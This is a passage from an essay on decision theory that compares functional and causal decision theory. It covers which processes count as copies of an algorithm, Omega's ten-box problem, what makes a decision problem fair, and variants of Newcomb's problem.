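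Causal agents who count real simulations don't need these suppositions. Each considers what would happen if this copy took one box, just as a person might consider what would happen if she turned left. This is another answer to the charge that the weights are redundant, but it again requires real simulations.

### Which processes are instances?

The functional theorist has to recognise instances even though she doesn't have to count them. *Functional Decision Theory* repeats MacAskill's example of an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the minus sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the calculators are running different algorithms. If it means "positive", they are running the same one. MacAskill concludes that there are only two physical processes, and that whether they share an algorithm depends on how people interpret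 them.

He adds that a loose enough standard would count too many things as copies. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's reasoning, she would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice.

One of several commenters who replied to *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, the LessWrong copy of the essay, proposed that two calculators are running the same algorithm, in the sense that matters, if knowing the output of one helps someone work out the output of the other. The commenter admitted that this test is useful only for computations hard enough for the shortcut to save work. But an agent who is still deciding doesn't yet know her own output, so the test can apply to her.

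The commenter illustrates this with twins in a prisoner's dilemma. One is in a red room and the other in a blue room, and their programs are written in languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. One twin assumes that her reasoning leads her to cooperate. She can swap the colours throughout that reasoning to get valid reasoning for the other room. She can also prove that translating a program between the languages never changes what it does. She concludes that if she cooperates, her twin does too.

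This works well for the calculators and the twins because someone can prove the connection. It helps less with a brother, or with an Omega that uses a rough model of the person, where there is similarity but no proof of a connection. The essay's complaint is strongest in those cases. A commenter on the essay's original page thinks the philosopher David Chalmers has a workable account of when a physical system implements a computation, and that under it the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

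Another reply is that causal decision theory has similar problems. According to one commenter on the LessWrong copy, standard definitions of causation rely on the idea of an intervention, and their explanations of that idea are somewhat circular. This is a fair point about foundations, but in practice people agree much more about whether pressing a switch turns on a light than about whether two brains are running the same algorithm.

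People who count copies can't take much comfort from these difficulties, because they face much the same question about what counts as a copy.

### The ten boxes

Defenders of functional and updateless theories often say that agents who follow these theories end up with the most money. A problem from an online discussion tests this standard.

Omega shows the chooser ten numbered boxes and lets her take one. Exactly one contains $1,000,000. Omega explains that it has simulated a certain type of agent many times in this problem, worked out which box that type is least likely to take, and put the prize there. If several boxes tie, it uses the lowest-numbered one.

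An agent of the simulated type wins with the probability she gives to her least likely box. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be above 1/10, so her best chance of winning is 1/10, which she gets by picking each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, and Omega puts the prize in box 1. An agent of a different type can work this out, take box 1 and get $1,000,000, while the simulated type averages $100,000. With a thousand boxes, the simulated type would average $1,000.

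If the simulated type is a causal thirder, she can't even settle on picking evenly. Suppose she expects to pick evenly. If she is the original, she knows the prize is in box 1 and should take it. If she is part of the prediction, she has no reason to prefer another box, because an original who picks evenly has one chance in ten wherever Omega puts the prize. Picking evenly is therefore the best policy but isn't ratifiable. Omega's response changes abruptly when one box becomes even slightly less likely than the rest, so this is another problem that no choice of weights can solve.

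The outsider's advantage depends on Omega knowing the exact probabilities. If Omega only counted the choices of many simulations that randomised independently, the least popular box could be any of the ten, and taking box 1 would win little more than a tenth of the time.

Participants in the discussion found other ways to help the simulated type. Suppose each member has a favourite number, 1 or 2, which depends on some detail of her program, and always takes the box with that number. If Omega simulates just one member, the prize goes in box 2 if she favours 1 and in box 1 if she favours 2. A member who doesn't know which kind Omega simulated has an even chance of winning, and so does an outsider. But if Omega samples the whole type, boxes 1 and 2 are both popular and the prize goes in box 3. The result depends on whether agents with different favourite numbers count as the same type, which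 is again the question of what counts as an instance.

### What a fair test would be

Nobody thinks that a theory is bad just because Omega could punish its followers. A participant in the same discussion imagined "alphabetic decision theory", whose followers choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Omega could make them the richest people in the world by paying them for following the theory. Yudkowsky therefore calls a problem fair only if the payoff depends on what the agent does and what others predict she will do, not on how she reaches her decision.

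The ten-box problem seems to pass this test, since anyone who takes box 1 gets the prize. Defenders of the simulated type reply that Omega still discriminates, because it chose which type to simulate and could have set the same trap for any other type. If Omega simulated each chooser individually, there would be no outsiders, and nobody could do better than one chance in ten.

*Functional Decision Theory* imagines a predictor who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem and nothing to anyone who would one-box. The essay argues that Newcomb's problem is no fairer than this case, because it also ties a person's money to her views about a decision problem. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that someone can invent a case like the predictor's against any theory, and that functional decision theory wins in fair problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker.

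Schwarz doubts that there is a neutral way to say which problems are fair. If the payoff may depend only on the agent's behaviour, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box. If evidential dependence counts, evidential decision theory will often do better than functional decision theory.

The result also depends on which people one compares. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, so people who would refuse are rarely threatened. Refusers therefore do better across the whole population, but among people who have been threatened, those who pay do far better. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however people came to face them, but admits he can't prove this is the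 right test.

Schwarz also describes a case in which functional decision theory seems to do badly even across a population. A person knows that having a child would make her miserable, and she believes that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, so it recommends that she have one. Someone in her position who follows causal decision theory stays childless and is happier. One commenter objected that the case is impossible because the father must have reasoned about his own father in the same way, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replied that he meant the two choices to be only probably the same. A causal agent who counts copies avoids the problem if she can tell that she isn't her father.

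Schwarz suggests he would design a successful agent for a world like ours to follow causal decision theory and care about others. It would cooperate with its twin because it cared about the twin's prison sentence. He says this agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But if it thought it might be Omega's simulation, its concern for others would be enough to make it take only one.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which average payoffs can rank theories. The agents' relevant beliefs must be correct, and following a theory must affect an agent's payoff only through the act she chooses. Under those conditions, the paper ranks causal above evidential decision theory. The conditions rule out an Omega that pays people for following alphabetic decision theory. It is less obvious that they rule out the ten boxes, where the theory affects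 the outsider's winnings only by leading her to choose box 1.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent can choose well and still end up poorer than another agent. Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a causal thirder or someone who always takes both boxes. Everyone's transparent box holds $1,000, and Omega puts $1 million in everyone's opaque box if the simulation takes only that box. The thirder gives herself a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, so she takes only the opaque box. She averages $500,000, and the two-boxer averages $501,000. The two-boxer always gets $1,000 more, but the million is there half the time only because thirders take one box. If thirders took both, everyone would leave with $1,000.
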